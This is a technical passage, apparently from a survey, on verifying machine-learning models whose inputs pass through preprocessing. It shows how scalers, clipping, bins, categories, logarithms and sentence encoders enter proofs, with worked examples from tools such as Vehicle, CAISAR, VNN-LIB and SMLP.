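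Several packages do this. OMLT, which embeds trained models in optimisation problems, uses equations of this form for both inputs and outputs (OMLT, *Scaling*). Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues (2022) explain in *OMLT* that the user supplies the constants because model files, such as those in ONNX, the usual format for exchanging trained networks, may not contain them. Gurobi's *add_standard_scaler_constr* describes how the interface to the commercial solver Gurobi takes the constants from a fitted scaler in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and creates the scaled variables itself. The interface can also take a whole scikit-learn pipeline. This avoids errors in copying the constants by hand, but the scaler or pipeline must still be the one that the deployed system uses.

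A solver may follow either branch of a tree when an input is very near a threshold, because solvers accept tiny violations of their constraints, by default up to 10⁻⁶ in SCIP. The result can then differ drastically from the tree's own prediction. PySCIPOpt-ML lets the user separate the branches by a small margin, but this excludes inputs that lie within it. Allowing both branches is safer for a proof, because it can only add spurious counterexamples, while excluding inputs can hide a real one.

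In their 2025 work on credit approval, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues derive a constraint of this type for a linear support vector machine with a standard scaler. A solver chooses a raw change a_i for each feature of a rejected application from a finite list. If z_i is the present standardised value, the condition for approval is

Σ w_i a_i/σ_i + (Σ w_i z_i + b) ≥ 0

The bracket is the applicant's present score, which is known. It includes the means, and each change is multiplied by its folded weight w_i/σ_i. The scaler does not change binary features, so the derivation gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the same formula covers the whole record. The full version lets the solver choose among the listed changes by giving each one a variable that is 0 or 1 and requiring exactly one variable per feature to equal 1, and the constraint stays linear.

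The loan applicant who was refused at 37 had an income of $58,000 and a score of −0.2. If the listed raises are $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, the new scores are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Under the paper's convention, a score of zero counts as approval, so the smallest sufficient raise is $4,000. The bank approves only scores above zero, so this applicant would need a $6,000 raise.

Nguyen Thanh and colleagues' constraint can also be used in proofs, although they didn't try to prove anything about a set of inputs. If the solver establishes that no combination of the listed changes satisfies the constraint, then no such combination would get this applicant the loan. To prove that an approval is robust, one would let each a_i range over an interval and have the solver check that no score falls below zero.

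### What feature selection does to a proof

The matrix W D⁻¹ S has a column of zeros for every dropped feature. In the folded loan model, the bankruptcy flag has zero weight, so changing the flag alone can't change the score, and no verifier is needed to prove this.

The same fact limits the rules that a pipeline can satisfy. A model without the flag could satisfy the earlier rule against lending to bankrupt applicants, but only by rejecting every solvent applicant who has the same income and age as a bankrupt one. If the bank also wants to approve every solvent applicant with an income of at least $140,000, retraining can't make the model satisfy both rules. The bank must keep the flag or apply the bankruptcy rule outside the model.

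A rule about a dropped feature can still hold if other features carry its information. For example, the bank might drop age and use the length of the applicant's credit history instead. If nobody can start a credit history before turning 18, the history is at most age − 18 years long. A model that refuses everyone with less than three years of history then refuses everyone under 21, even though it never receives an age. To prove this, a verifier needs the inequality that links age to credit history. It also needs age as a variable in the raw input, with a weight of zero, because the rule cannot be stated without it.

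This is also why a zero weight on age is weak evidence of how the bank treats young people. With a zero weight, two applicants who differ only in age get the same score, but real 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds also differ in credit history.

Dropping principal components means that certain combined changes to the features don't affect the output. If the bank standardises income and age and keeps only the component that weights them equally, a 40-year-old who earns $50,000 gets the same result as a 30-year-old who earns $70,000. The second applicant is one standard deviation higher in income and one lower in age, so the two differences cancel.

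### Folding, an extra layer or a translated input set

Anyone who uses a network verifier has two alternatives to folding. They can prepend the scaler to the exported network as an extra layer, or leave the network unchanged and convert the allowed raw inputs into model units by hand.

| | Folding | Extra layer in the ONNX file | Translating the input set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactness in real arithmetic | Exact if the first layer is linear | Exact for any step the format can express | Exact for intervals and a scaler; usually too large a set for principal components |
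| Tool support | Same operations as the original network | The verifier must support the added operations | Same network as before |
| Main risk of error | Wrong constants or column order; a file that differs from the deployed one | Bugs in rarely used operations; a file that differs from the deployed one | A separate translation for each property, repeated whenever the constants change |

All three methods describe exactly the same problem with a plain scaler, but not with principal components. Take two standardised features z₁ and z₂, each between −1 and 1, and the components (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Each component ranges from −√2 to √2, but the two can't both be at an extreme. The possible pairs form a tilted square of area 4, and the smallest upright box around it has an area of 8. Robustness properties in the verifiers' annual contest typically use such boxes, with one interval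 per input (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Translating the set into a single box by hand would therefore double the set's area, and half of the box would be inputs that no raw input can produce.

An extra layer describes the set exactly, but simple bound propagation can lose the same information. For example, if the model's first layer adds the two components and divides by √2, it recovers z₁. Computing intervals one layer at a time gives a range from −2 to 2 for this output. Folding multiplies the two matrices first and gives the correct range, from −1 to 1.

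An unsupported operation in the file can stop a verifier from running. When Alberti and colleagues built the scaling into the ACAS Xu networks, the plain version of the verifier Marabou failed on every property because it didn't support the operation that joins the scaled numbers back into a vector. They also attribute part of the general slowdown to their translation, which splits the input into single numbers, although verifiers are optimised for large arrays. Folding would have kept the original operations and array sizes, but they didn't test it.

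A tool can reject even a simple scaler because of how it is written. For ONNX networks, Gurobi's *Supported Regression models* lists only matrix multiplications with added constants, and ReLUs, in strict sequence. A scaler fits if it is written as a diagonal weight matrix with added constants, but not as a separate subtraction and division. Exporting a whole scikit-learn pipeline to ONNX is convenient because the converter writes the fitted constants itself, but by default it produces a special scaling operation that isn't on Gurobi's list. That operation also multiplies by 1/σ instead of dividing by σ. In an example constructed to fail, ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler* shows the resulting rounding difference changing a tree's prediction by as much as 322.

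Folding leaves the verifier with features on very different scales, which can make it split them inefficiently. Suppose incomes span $100,000 and ages span 57 years, and the verifier always halves the widest interval. It will halve the income range eleven times before it splits age, even if age matters more to the decision. Measuring each interval in standard deviations avoids this problem, but the verifier then needs the scaling constants as well as the folded network.

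The choice also determines which file the proof is about. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification because the merged file isn't what runs in deployment. The same objection applies to a folded network unless the company deploys the folded file. Their new version of VNN-LIB allows one query to involve several networks, so the scaler can be a small network in its own file, and the query can require its outputs to equal the model's inputs. If the verifier supports such queries, the property can refer to raw units without any change to the model's file.

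## What if the preprocessing is not a linear rescaling?

Folding works for any preprocessing step of the form Ax + c. Many pipelines also clip extreme values, sort ages into bands, fill in blanks, take logarithms or turn words into numbers, which a linear layer can't do. A verifier can still handle most of these steps. It can treat a piecewise-linear step, such as clipping, exactly by checking each piece separately. It can bound a smooth curve, such as a logarithm, between straight lines, which keeps the proof sound but may cause false alarms.

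### Clipping, bins and missing values

Clipping replaces any value below a lower limit a with a, and any value above an upper limit b with b. Two ReLUs do this exactly:

clip(x) = a + max(0, x − a) − max(0, x − b)

Clipping a feature x to between a and b can be written as a + ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − b). Below a, both ReLUs are off and the result is a. Between the limits, only the first is on and the result is x. Above b, the second subtracts the excess over b, so the result is b. If the bank clips incomes to between $10,000 and $150,000, an income of $180,000 gives 10,000 + 170,000 − 30,000 = 150,000. Clipping therefore becomes a small extra layer in front of the network, and the scaler after it folds into the next layer. Each clipped feature adds three cases for a solver rather than four, because the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off.

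If the requirement covers a box, where each feature varies independently within its own interval, even this layer is unnecessary. Clipping preserves order, so one can clip the ends of each interval and verify the model on the values between the clipped ends. The same method works for any continuous, order-preserving step that acts on a single feature, such as taking the logarithm of income.

Clipping can also broaden a guarantee. The 44-year-old pump had a min-max value of 1.1. If the pipeline clips that value to 1, a proof for values from 0 to 1 covers pumps of every age. But the pipeline then can't distinguish a 44-year-old pump from one whose age somebody typed as 440.

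Binning replaces every value in a band with a single number. Suppose the bank replaces each age with the middle of its ten-year band, so that 30 to 39 becomes 35 and 40 to 49 becomes 45. The applicant aged 40 with an income of $58,000 now has a standardised age of 0.5 and a score of 1.4. At 39 the score would be −0.6. An error of one year can therefore reverse the approval, which it could not do without bins, but recording the applicant as up to nine years older would not change the score.

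A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't exactly reproduce the jump from one band to the next. A verifier has to treat each band as a separate case, with the feature fixed at one number. Three features with ten bands each give 1,000 combinations. Bands are easier to handle in decision trees, because the edge of a band is another threshold.

Filling in missing values also splits the proof into cases. The pipeline uses the income if it is present and otherwise substitutes a constant, such as the training mean. If n features may be missing, there are 2ⁿ patterns of missing values, and a proof about complete records covers only one of them.

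In the other patterns, leaving a field blank can turn a refusal into an approval. A 45-year-old who earns $20,000 has a score of −1.5 + 1 = −0.5, so the bank refuses the loan. If the same applicant leaves the income blank and the pipeline fills in the mean of $50,000, the score is 1 and the bank approves the loan. A sensible rule would forbid this, but as with the dropped bankruptcy flag, checking the model alone can't find the violation. Instead of using the mean, some pipelines copy the missing value from the most similar training records, and a proof then has to include those records and a case for each possible choice among them.

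### Categories

One-hot encoding might turn an applicant's housing into these columns:

| Housing | owns | rents | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rents | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 would take less space, but it would put renting halfway between the other two. With one-hot columns, multiplying by the first layer's weights selects the weights for the active category, so each category adds its own constant to each neuron. A verifier can therefore check k categories as k ordinary problems, but ten features with five categories each have almost 10 million combinations.

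The usual shortcut lets every column vary independently between 0 and 1, which avoids these cases but allows impossible records. Even if each column can only be 0 or 1, three columns have eight combinations, and five of those are impossible because they put a person in no category, in two at once, or in all three. With ten categories, only 10 of the 1,024 combinations are possible.

Suppose a small tree approves anyone whose "white" column is above 0.5, then anyone whose "black" column is above 0.5, and refuses everyone else. If those are the only two categories, the tree approves everybody and so treats both groups alike. But a verifier that lets the two columns vary independently also checks the point (0, 0), which the tree refuses, and reports unfair treatment.

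Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), in *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers*, removed this kind of false alarm from a verifier called Silva. For each leaf of a tree, Silva collects the tests on the path to it and checks whether any input in a box passes them all. This is exact for numerical features, because each test compares one feature with a threshold. For categorical features, they added the constraints that every column must be 0 or 1 and that the columns for one feature must sum to 1. They illustrate the problem with a forest of two trees in which the invalid encoding (0, 0) causes a tie. That forest also gives white and black people different labels, so the example isn't a clean false alarm.

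They used the verifier to measure how often similar people get the same label. One version counted people as similar if their numerical features differed by at most 0.3 standardised units, which equals 3.95 years for age in a set of census records. Another counted people as similar if they differed only in sensitive categories, such as gender or race, and a third combined the two. They also used the verifier during training, so that the search for a tree rewarded both accuracy and fairness.

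On average over five datasets, ordinary random forests were fair to 65.06% of the people in the test data when only the sensitive categories changed, and to 46.67% under the combined definition. The specially trained trees reached 100.00% and 90.58%, but their accuracy was 74.85%, compared with 78.41% for the forests. The trees were also far smaller. On a set of health records, the tree had 84 leaves and the forest had over 2.5 million.

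Some of this fairness was easy to achieve, since a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this definition. On the German credit data, the trained tree had two leaves, and its average success rate over the two classes was 52.54%, barely above the 50% that a constant answer would score. The crime data gave a more convincing result, with fairness under the combined definition rising from 32.08% to 75.19% while accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The experiments compare models rather than verifiers, so they don't show how many false alarms the one-hot constraint removed. Ranzato and colleagues also dropped rows and columns with missing values during preprocessing, so their results don't extend to incomplete records.

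One of their conversions to raw units looks like a mistake. For the German data, they equate 0.2 standardised units with 0.24 years. That would make the standard deviation of the borrowers' ages 1.2 years, which is implausibly small given their median age of 33.

### Logarithms, squares and a speech recogniser

A logarithm has no straight pieces, so a verifier that works with linear constraints encloses it between two lines. Over an interval from l to u, the line joining the ends of the curve lies below it, and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it. For the natural logarithm between 1 and 3, this gives

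0.549(x − 1) ≤ log x ≤ 0.693 + 0.5(x − 2)

The lower line is up to about 0.15 below the curve. For inputs between 2 and 3, the corresponding gap is only about 0.02, so splitting the input set into narrower pieces makes the gap much smaller.

The square curves the other way, so the line joining its endpoints lies above it and the tangent lies below. Between 1 and 5, the tangent at the midpoint is 6x − 9, which equals −3 at x = 1. This is a valid lower bound for x², but it can't be used if the next step takes a logarithm, which is undefined for negative numbers.

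*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem in Prover, the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers that use an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before. Prover replaces the problematic tangent with one that stays at or above 0.00001 on the interval. In the example above, that line is almost exactly 4x − 4. If the interval includes zero, Prover uses zero as the lower bound.

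The proof starts from the sound wave, which the pipeline cuts into short frames. A first matrix multiplication reduces the imbalance between low and high frequencies, fades out the edges of each frame and applies a Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency the frame contains. The pipeline then squares the results, uses a second matrix to add the squares in frequency bands modelled on human hearing, and finally takes logarithms. Prover treats both matrices exactly and uses the straight-line bounds only for the squares and logarithms. It then bounds the multiplications inside the LSTM in a similar way.

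Ryou and colleagues allowed every sample of the recording to change by a small amount, measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample. At −80 dB the change is one ten-thousandth of the loudest sample, and at −100 dB it is ten times smaller. For each test they took the first 100 recordings that the classifier got right. With a vocabulary of 35 words, they certified 75% of them at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

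A second experiment, on spoken digits, shows how much the bounds on the preprocessing matter. When Ryou and colleagues bounded the squares and logarithms with straight lines, a simpler version of Prover certified 86% of recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. With plain intervals, the rates fell to 61% and 20%. Each sound sample affects many of the model inputs, and plain intervals don't capture how those inputs vary together.

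The certificates for the 35-word classifier cover very quiet disturbances, closer to rounding error than to background noise. Ordinary 16-bit audio can't record a change smaller than about −90 dB relative to the loudest sound it can store, so a disturbance at −100 dB is less than one step of the format.

Progress since then has been modest on speech. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept the squares and logarithms in the proof and tightened the bounds on the LSTM's multiplications. On the 35 words, its verifier, DeepPrism, certified 46% at −100 dB, compared with 44% for the simpler version of Prover, and both certified 3% at −80 dB. On one network that reads handwritten digits, the same idea raised the rate from 45% to 83%. The bounds on the preprocessing, which DeepPrism was not designed to improve, may therefore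 be limiting the results on speech.

Other recent work provides only a statistical guarantee. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a classifier of genuine and fake speech errs when a transformation with random settings alters the audio. Even when this bound is low, some settings may still cause errors.

Randomised smoothing needs no formula for the preprocessing, because it only runs the classifier on noisy copies of the input. But it matters where the noise is added. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) added noise either to the sound wave or to the features computed from it, the logarithms of the energy in each frequency band. On a collection of environmental sounds, they certified 68.42% of clips with noise on the features and 65.53% with noise on the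 wave. The higher figure is for changes to the features, which nobody has translated into changes to the sound.

Clipping the wave after adding the noise lowered the certified share from 92.25% to 80.05% on spoken commands and from 68.70% to 53.70% on environmental sounds. The certificate then covers the clipping and the classifier together, which is appropriate only if the deployed pipeline also clips. The drop was probably large mainly because clipping removed part of the sound, not because it changed the noise. The reported signal strengths imply that a typical sample had a magnitude of about 1, so clipping at −1 and 1 cut off much of the sound.

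### Sentences as points in space

Text pipelines often use a neural network called an encoder to turn a sentence into a list of numbers, called its vector. The encoder is meant to give nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings. A classifier then takes the vector as input. A robustness proof covers a region around one vector, in the hope that the region contains the vectors of other ways to phrase the sentence.

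A region of the encoder's output space may contain no sentences. Sentences are discrete, so changing even one letter makes the vector jump to a new point, and almost all the points in between correspond to no sentence. No one can run the encoder backwards to see which sentences a region contains, so a counterexample is a vector that may not correspond to any sentence.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, measured the problem on two tasks for a chatbot's safety filter: recognising questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and recognising medical queries. Their classifier received 30 numbers per sentence. They drew a region around each of 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical queries, and counted how many regions the verifier ERAN could certify. They then altered the original sentences with typing errors, changes of wording and, for the medical queries,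 machine-written rephrasings. This produced 144,500 altered robot questions and 11,209 altered medical queries, and they counted how many fell inside any region.

| Region around each sentence | Robot questions: regions certified | Robot questions: new sentences inside | Medical queries: regions certified | Medical queries: new sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
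| Cube of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5% | 28.49% |
| Box around altered versions | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes look excellent on the share certified alone, but for the medical queries they contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Making the radius ten times larger multiplies the volume by 10³⁰ in 30 dimensions. The larger cubes contained far more sentences, but ERAN could certify almost none of them.

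The last row shows a better choice of region. Casadio and colleagues made several altered versions of each sentence and drew the smallest box around their vectors, after rotating the space to make the boxes tighter. They also trained the classifier on the worst points they could find in such boxes and used Marabou, a more precise verifier. The certified share reached 45.12% for the robot questions and 82.24% for the medical queries.

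The sentence counts make these boxes look somewhat better than they are. They include sentences in boxes that the verifier failed to certify, and the new sentences came from the same originals and the same kinds of alteration as the boxes. Sentences that users type may fall inside the boxes less often.

A region can also contain sentences that should have different labels. One of the robot questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased it as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation, dropping the question of whether they are human. If both vectors lie in a certified box, the classifier provably gives them the same label, which is wrong for one of them. Two annotators checked 50 machine rephrasings from the robot dataset. One judged that 78% kept the correct label, and the other judged that 70% did.

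For a short list of edits, one can run the whole pipeline, including the encoder, on every edited sentence instead of reasoning about regions. This is a proof by cases, and it covers only the sentences on the list. But if each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of five synonyms, there are already about 60 million sentences to check.

### When the preprocessing is arbitrary code

Some pipelines parse dates, search text for patterns, query a database or call a library that decodes and resizes images. A proof that includes such code needs a mathematical model of it, and someone must show that the code behaves like the model. A rough model can be enough. If a conventional program analyser proves that a date parser always returns an age from 0 to 120, a network verifier can start from that interval. The verifier then has to allow every age in the interval for every record, which may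 cause false alarms, and it can't check a rule about the date itself.

Without a model of the preprocessing code, the proof has to start from the code's output. The deployed program can still check that each model input lies in the verified set and send any other record to a member of staff, so that the proof covers every automatic decision. An input can pass this check and still be wrong. For example, a parser that swaps the day and month of birth can get an applicant's age wrong by more than ten months, and the resulting input will usually still be in the verified set.

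## How is a requirement in real units checked against a model that sees scaled inputs?

Closing the embedding gap means proving that a property of the network's scaled inputs and outputs implies the requirement in real units. This implication extends the transfer rule to outputs.

Daggitt and colleagues give each property in their three-part proof a symbol. Let s be the program around the pipeline, such as the control loop of a car, and let h be the function that makes its decisions. Ψ is the safety property of the whole program, Φ the requirement on h in real units, and Ξ the property of the network in scaled units. The proof needs three statements:

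- for every function h, if Φ(h) then Ψ(s(h))
- for every network g, if Ξ(g) then Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
- Ξ(f)

Here u ∘ g ∘ e applies the preprocessing e, then the network g, then the output conversion u. Substituting the trained network f for g and the whole pipeline for h gives Ψ for the complete program. The trained network appears only in Ξ(f), so only Ξ(f) needs a new proof after retraining, provided that the preprocessing stays the same. If the engineers also refit the scaler, e changes, and the link between Ξ and Φ needs a new proof too.

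### A car in a cross-wind

In Daggitt and colleagues' example, a car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a cross-wind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. At each time step, the controller takes the current and previous readings and returns a change in sideways velocity. The safety property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road, as long as the wind speed never shifts by more than 1 metre per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

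The requirement Φ on the controller is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25 metres,

−1.25 < c + 2r − r′ < 1.25

where r is the current reading, r′ the previous one and c the controller's output.

The 3.25 is half the road's width plus the sensor error. The 1.25 follows from how the car moves. In each step, its position changes by its velocity plus the wind speed. If the car has just moved from p′ to p, its next move will be the same distance, p − p′, plus the correction c and any change in the wind. Its next position is therefore

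2p − p′ + c + (change in wind)

Sensor errors can make 2r − r′ differ from 2p − p′ by up to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, and the wind can add another metre. So the car's next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The car is still on the road, and the same reasoning applies to the following step. Daggitt and colleagues proved the safety property by induction in Agda, an interactive theorem prover.

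The controller is a network with three densely connected layers. As before, the scaler turns each reading x into (x + 4)/8, so the limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output needs no conversion. To translate the rest of the rule, let x₀ and x₁ be the scaled current and previous readings and y₀ the network's output. Solving the scaler's equation gives r = 8x₀ − 4 and r′ = 8x₁ − 4, so

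c + 2r − r′ = y₀ + 2(8x₀ − 4) − (8x₁ − 4) = 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ − 4

The controller breaks the upper limit if this is at least 1.25, and the lower limit if it is at most −1.25. Adding 4 to both sides gives two linear queries:

- is there an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≥ 5.25?
- is there an input with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y₀ ≤ 2.75?

Both queries also require x₀ and x₁ to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625. If the verifier shows that neither query has a solution, the rule holds for every pair of readings within 3.25 metres.

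A solution in this form would be hard to interpret. Suppose a badly trained network returns −3 when x₀ = 0.9 and x₁ = 0.5. Then 14.4 − 4 − 3 = 7.4, which is above 5.25, so the rule fails. In metres, the car was on the centre line, has drifted 3.2 metres to one side in one step, and gets a correction of only 3. Even with a perfect sensor and a steady wind, it will be 3.4 metres from the centre after the next step, which is off the road.

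### What the Vehicle compiler automates

Daggitt and colleagues' compiler, Vehicle, does this translation. The user writes the rule in metres and the scaler as an ordinary function, and Vehicle produces the two queries for the verifier Marabou. To do so, it eliminates every variable in real units. If an equation ties the variable to a network input, as the scaler does for each reading, the compiler solves the equation and substitutes the result (Gaussian elimination). If the variable has only upper and lower bounds, the compiler combines each lower bound with each upper bound (Fourier–Motzkin elimination).

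Combining bounds is useful when the pipeline drops a feature, as when the bank in the earlier example replaces age with length of credit history. For an applicant under 21, age is at least 18 plus the years of credit history, and less than 21. Combining the two bounds removes age and leaves a credit history of less than 3 years.

Vehicle makes specifications easier to write and read, but it can't prove anything that Marabou can't. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and checks only whether a solution exists. A specification that takes the logarithm of income therefore produces an error, and so does one that alternates "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every income there is an age at which the bank approves". Some of the example specifications have more than 300 lines, so the compiler also reports where the unsupported part comes from.

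The translation is a program and could contain mistakes. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into verifier queries is sound, assuming that networks compute with real numbers. They proved the same for a second translation, which turns the specification into a training penalty so that engineers train for the same property they later verify. They have not formalised the export of results to Agda. Agda also doesn't check the proof about the network, so the result there depends on Vehicle correctly reporting that Marabou succeeded.

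### Translating an ACAS Xu property by hand

In the car example, only the inputs are scaled. ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, also needs a conversion on the output. The benchmark has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation. Each network takes the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

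Property 1 is the earlier rule that limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Since a high score counts against an advisory, the rule limits how strongly the network can reject "clear of conflict", but doesn't require the network to choose it. A tutorial, CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, lists the original thresholds, and they match those in the work of Alberti and colleagues, who built the CAISAR platform. The example specification distributed with CAISAR contains the scaling constants. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the range gives:

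| Quantity | Original condition | Mean | Range | Scaled condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder | at least 55,947.691 ft | 19,791 | 60,261 | at least 0.6000015 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 ft/s | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder's speed | at most 60 ft/s | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | 7.51888 | 373.94992 | at most 3.99113 |

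The property leaves both angles free, so each scaled angle can be anything from −0.5 to 0.5.

The tutorial also gives the property as a query in scaled numbers, which can be checked against the table. The speed and score limits agree, but the lower distance limit is 0.6 in the query and 0.6000015 in the table. CAISAR's specification probably left out the decimals of the mean distance, since the tutorial for Vehicle gives it as 19,791.091 feet, which makes the limit exactly 0.6. The difference is about an inch. For a system that uses the mean without its decimals, the query starts an inch earlier than it needs to, which is harmless. But the query's upper limit, about 0.67986, equals 60,760 feet only with the full mean. Without the decimals it is an inch less, so a proof from this query would not quite reach 60,760 feet for that system.

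A more important difference between the two sets of constants is that Vehicle's tutorial divides one's own speed by 1,200, while CAISAR's divides it by 1,100. Vehicle's tutorial checks Property 3, which forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The property applies only if one's own speed is at least 980. The tutorial reports a counterexample at 980, which its scaler turns into (980 − 650)/1,200 = 0.275. With CAISAR's constant, a model input of 0.275 means a speed of 650 + 0.275 × 1,100 = 952.5, which is too slow for the property to apply. The scaled queries in CAISAR's tutorial support 1,100, because their speed limit is 0.3, which equals (980 − 650)/1,100. If 1,100 is right, the reported counterexample doesn't refute the property, although the network may still violate it at another input.

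### Queries that contain only scaled numbers

The scaled version of Property 1 is a list of limits such as "the fourth input is between 0.45 and 0.5". It contains no means, ranges or units, so a reader has to look elsewhere to interpret the numbers. Descriptions of ACAS Xu differ on the units. Vehicle's tutorial gives the distance in metres and the speeds in metres per second, but NNV's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for another verifier, uses feet and feet per second. Feet are far more plausible, since a speed of 1,145 metres per second is more than three times the speed of sound. The unit labels in Vehicle's tutorial are only comments, so the compiler can't detect the mistake.

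The tutorials also describe the third input differently. CAISAR's tutorial defines it as the intruder's heading relative to one's own, while NNV's describes it as the angle to one's own aircraft, measured from the intruder's heading. Property 3 requires this input to be at least 3.10 radians, or nearly 180 degrees. An intruder directly ahead is then flying towards one's own aircraft under CAISAR's definition, which is the case the property is meant to cover, but away from it under NNV's. The verifier would give the same answer to the same scaled query in both tutorials, but the two definitions would lead to opposite conclusions about which encounters are safe.

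CAISAR's newer specification avoids some of this ambiguity by including the conversions. Its language, WhyML, comes from Why3, an established platform for verifying conventional programs. For Property 1, the specification defines a function that takes the raw input i and computes

j = normalise(i)
o = the network's score for "clear of conflict" on j
result = o × 373.94992 + 7.51888

The precondition applies the original limits on distance and speed to i, and the postcondition requires the result to be at most 1,500. An aviation expert can check these numbers without knowing how the network scales its inputs, but still needs to know the units, because WhyML treats feet and metres alike as plain numbers.

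The specification also keeps an older version of the property, which starts from a scaled input and converts it back to check the precondition. The two versions are equivalent for ACAS Xu in real arithmetic, because the scaler is reversible. For a pipeline that drops or clips features, only the version that starts from the raw input works in general, because you can't recover the original record from the model input.

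When CAISAR builds these conversions into the network, it replaces division by a constant with multiplication by the reciprocal, implemented as a matrix multiplication. With the conversions included, PyRAT took 11 seconds on Property 1 instead of 8, and nnenum still took 4. The Python version of Marabou took 5 seconds without the conversions, but timed out after about four minutes with them.

### VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries

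CAISAR translates its specifications into VNN-LIB to run existing verifiers. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation of the property, so the property holds if no input satisfies the query. In version 1 of VNN-LIB, the network's inputs are X0, X1, ... and its outputs are Y0, Y1, ...

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version on 14 December 2025. Roy and colleagues set out its theoretical foundations the following year. Version 1 had no official grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants, and no precise definition of what a query means. Version 2 has both, and its developers have formalised the whole standard in Agda. A query now starts by declaring each network, with the number format and dimensions of every input and output. It can also declare that two networks are copies of each other, which lets a verifier reuse bounds from one when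 analysing the other.

A declaration can give an input the type float32, but there is no type for feet or for standardised values. Nor does the grammar have separate variables for raw inputs. The declared variables are all inputs, outputs or internal values of networks. Even so, the author of a query can make the scaling visible, because assertions may contain addition and multiplication. The distance condition of Property 1 is usually

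(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.6))

but one can also write it as

(assert (>= (+ (* 60261.0 X[0,0]) 19791.0) 55947.691))

which contains the scaling constants and the original threshold. This approach works for a plain scaler. If the requirement mentions a dropped feature, the query has no variable for it, unless the author declares the preprocessing as another network.

Version 2 also makes query authors choose between number formats. A query with float32 variables is about the network's actual arithmetic. An author who accepts real arithmetic instead must use the type "real" throughout, which lets the verifier ignore rounding but means the answer may be wrong for the program that runs.

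Verifiers don't have to support the whole language. Those that conform to version 2 have a command that lists the parts they support. VNN-LIB maintains a solver database that installs each registered verifier, runs this command and publishes the list. Daggitt also planned to have a team of students help developers upgrade their tools during 2026.

### SMLP: from a data file to a proof

Vehicle and CAISAR start from a trained network. *SMLP* (Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin, 2024) describes the Symbolic Machine Learning Prover, a tool that also prepares the data and trains the model. Intel has used it to analyse and optimise the analog parts of hardware designs. The tool reads a table of measurements and can select features with the MRMR algorithm, which looks for features that are informative about the output without repeating each other. It can then apply min-max scaling to the features,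 the outputs or both. Finally, it trains a neural network, a polynomial or a tree model and translates it into a formula for a solver.

Users of SMLP state properties in the original units. In the manual's small example, the feature x1 runs from −0.82 to 9.55 in the data, and the specification allows values from 0 to 10. One assertion is (y2³ + p2)/2 > 6, where y2 is an output and p2 a feature. This could never be true if both variables were scaled to between 0 and 1, because the left side would be at most 1. The manual also requires reports to use the original scale, so scaled values must be converted back. The one exception is optimisation, where SMLP rescales the quantity it maximises to between 0 and 1.

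A proof in original units about a model trained on scaled data must include the scaler. SMLP saves the fitted scalers with the model and builds the model's formula internally, but the manual doesn't explain how that formula includes the scaler. Users have to trust this step or inspect the code, whereas Vehicle and CAISAR users write the scaler into the specification themselves. SMLP also fills in missing feature values with the most common value in the column before it trains the model or makes predictions. The formula takes complete records as input, so the proof covers only those.

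SMLP has its own version of robustness, which separates the inputs that the environment determines from the "knobs" that a designer sets, such as the thickness of a wire. To verify an assertion for a chosen setting p*, the tool checks that the assertion holds for every allowed input and every setting p with

‖p − p*‖ ≤ r

The radius r can be expressed in the knob's own units or as a fraction of its value. Unlike the 0.1 in the loan example, a relative radius of 0.1 does mean ten per cent, so a knob set to 7 may vary from 6.3 to 7.7.

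A knob setting can satisfy an assertion without being robust. Suppose the output is 0 when the knob is at or below 0, and equals the knob's value when it is above 0. The assertion that the output is at most 0 holds at a setting of 0, but fails within any positive radius around that setting. At a setting of −1, the assertion holds for any radius up to 1.

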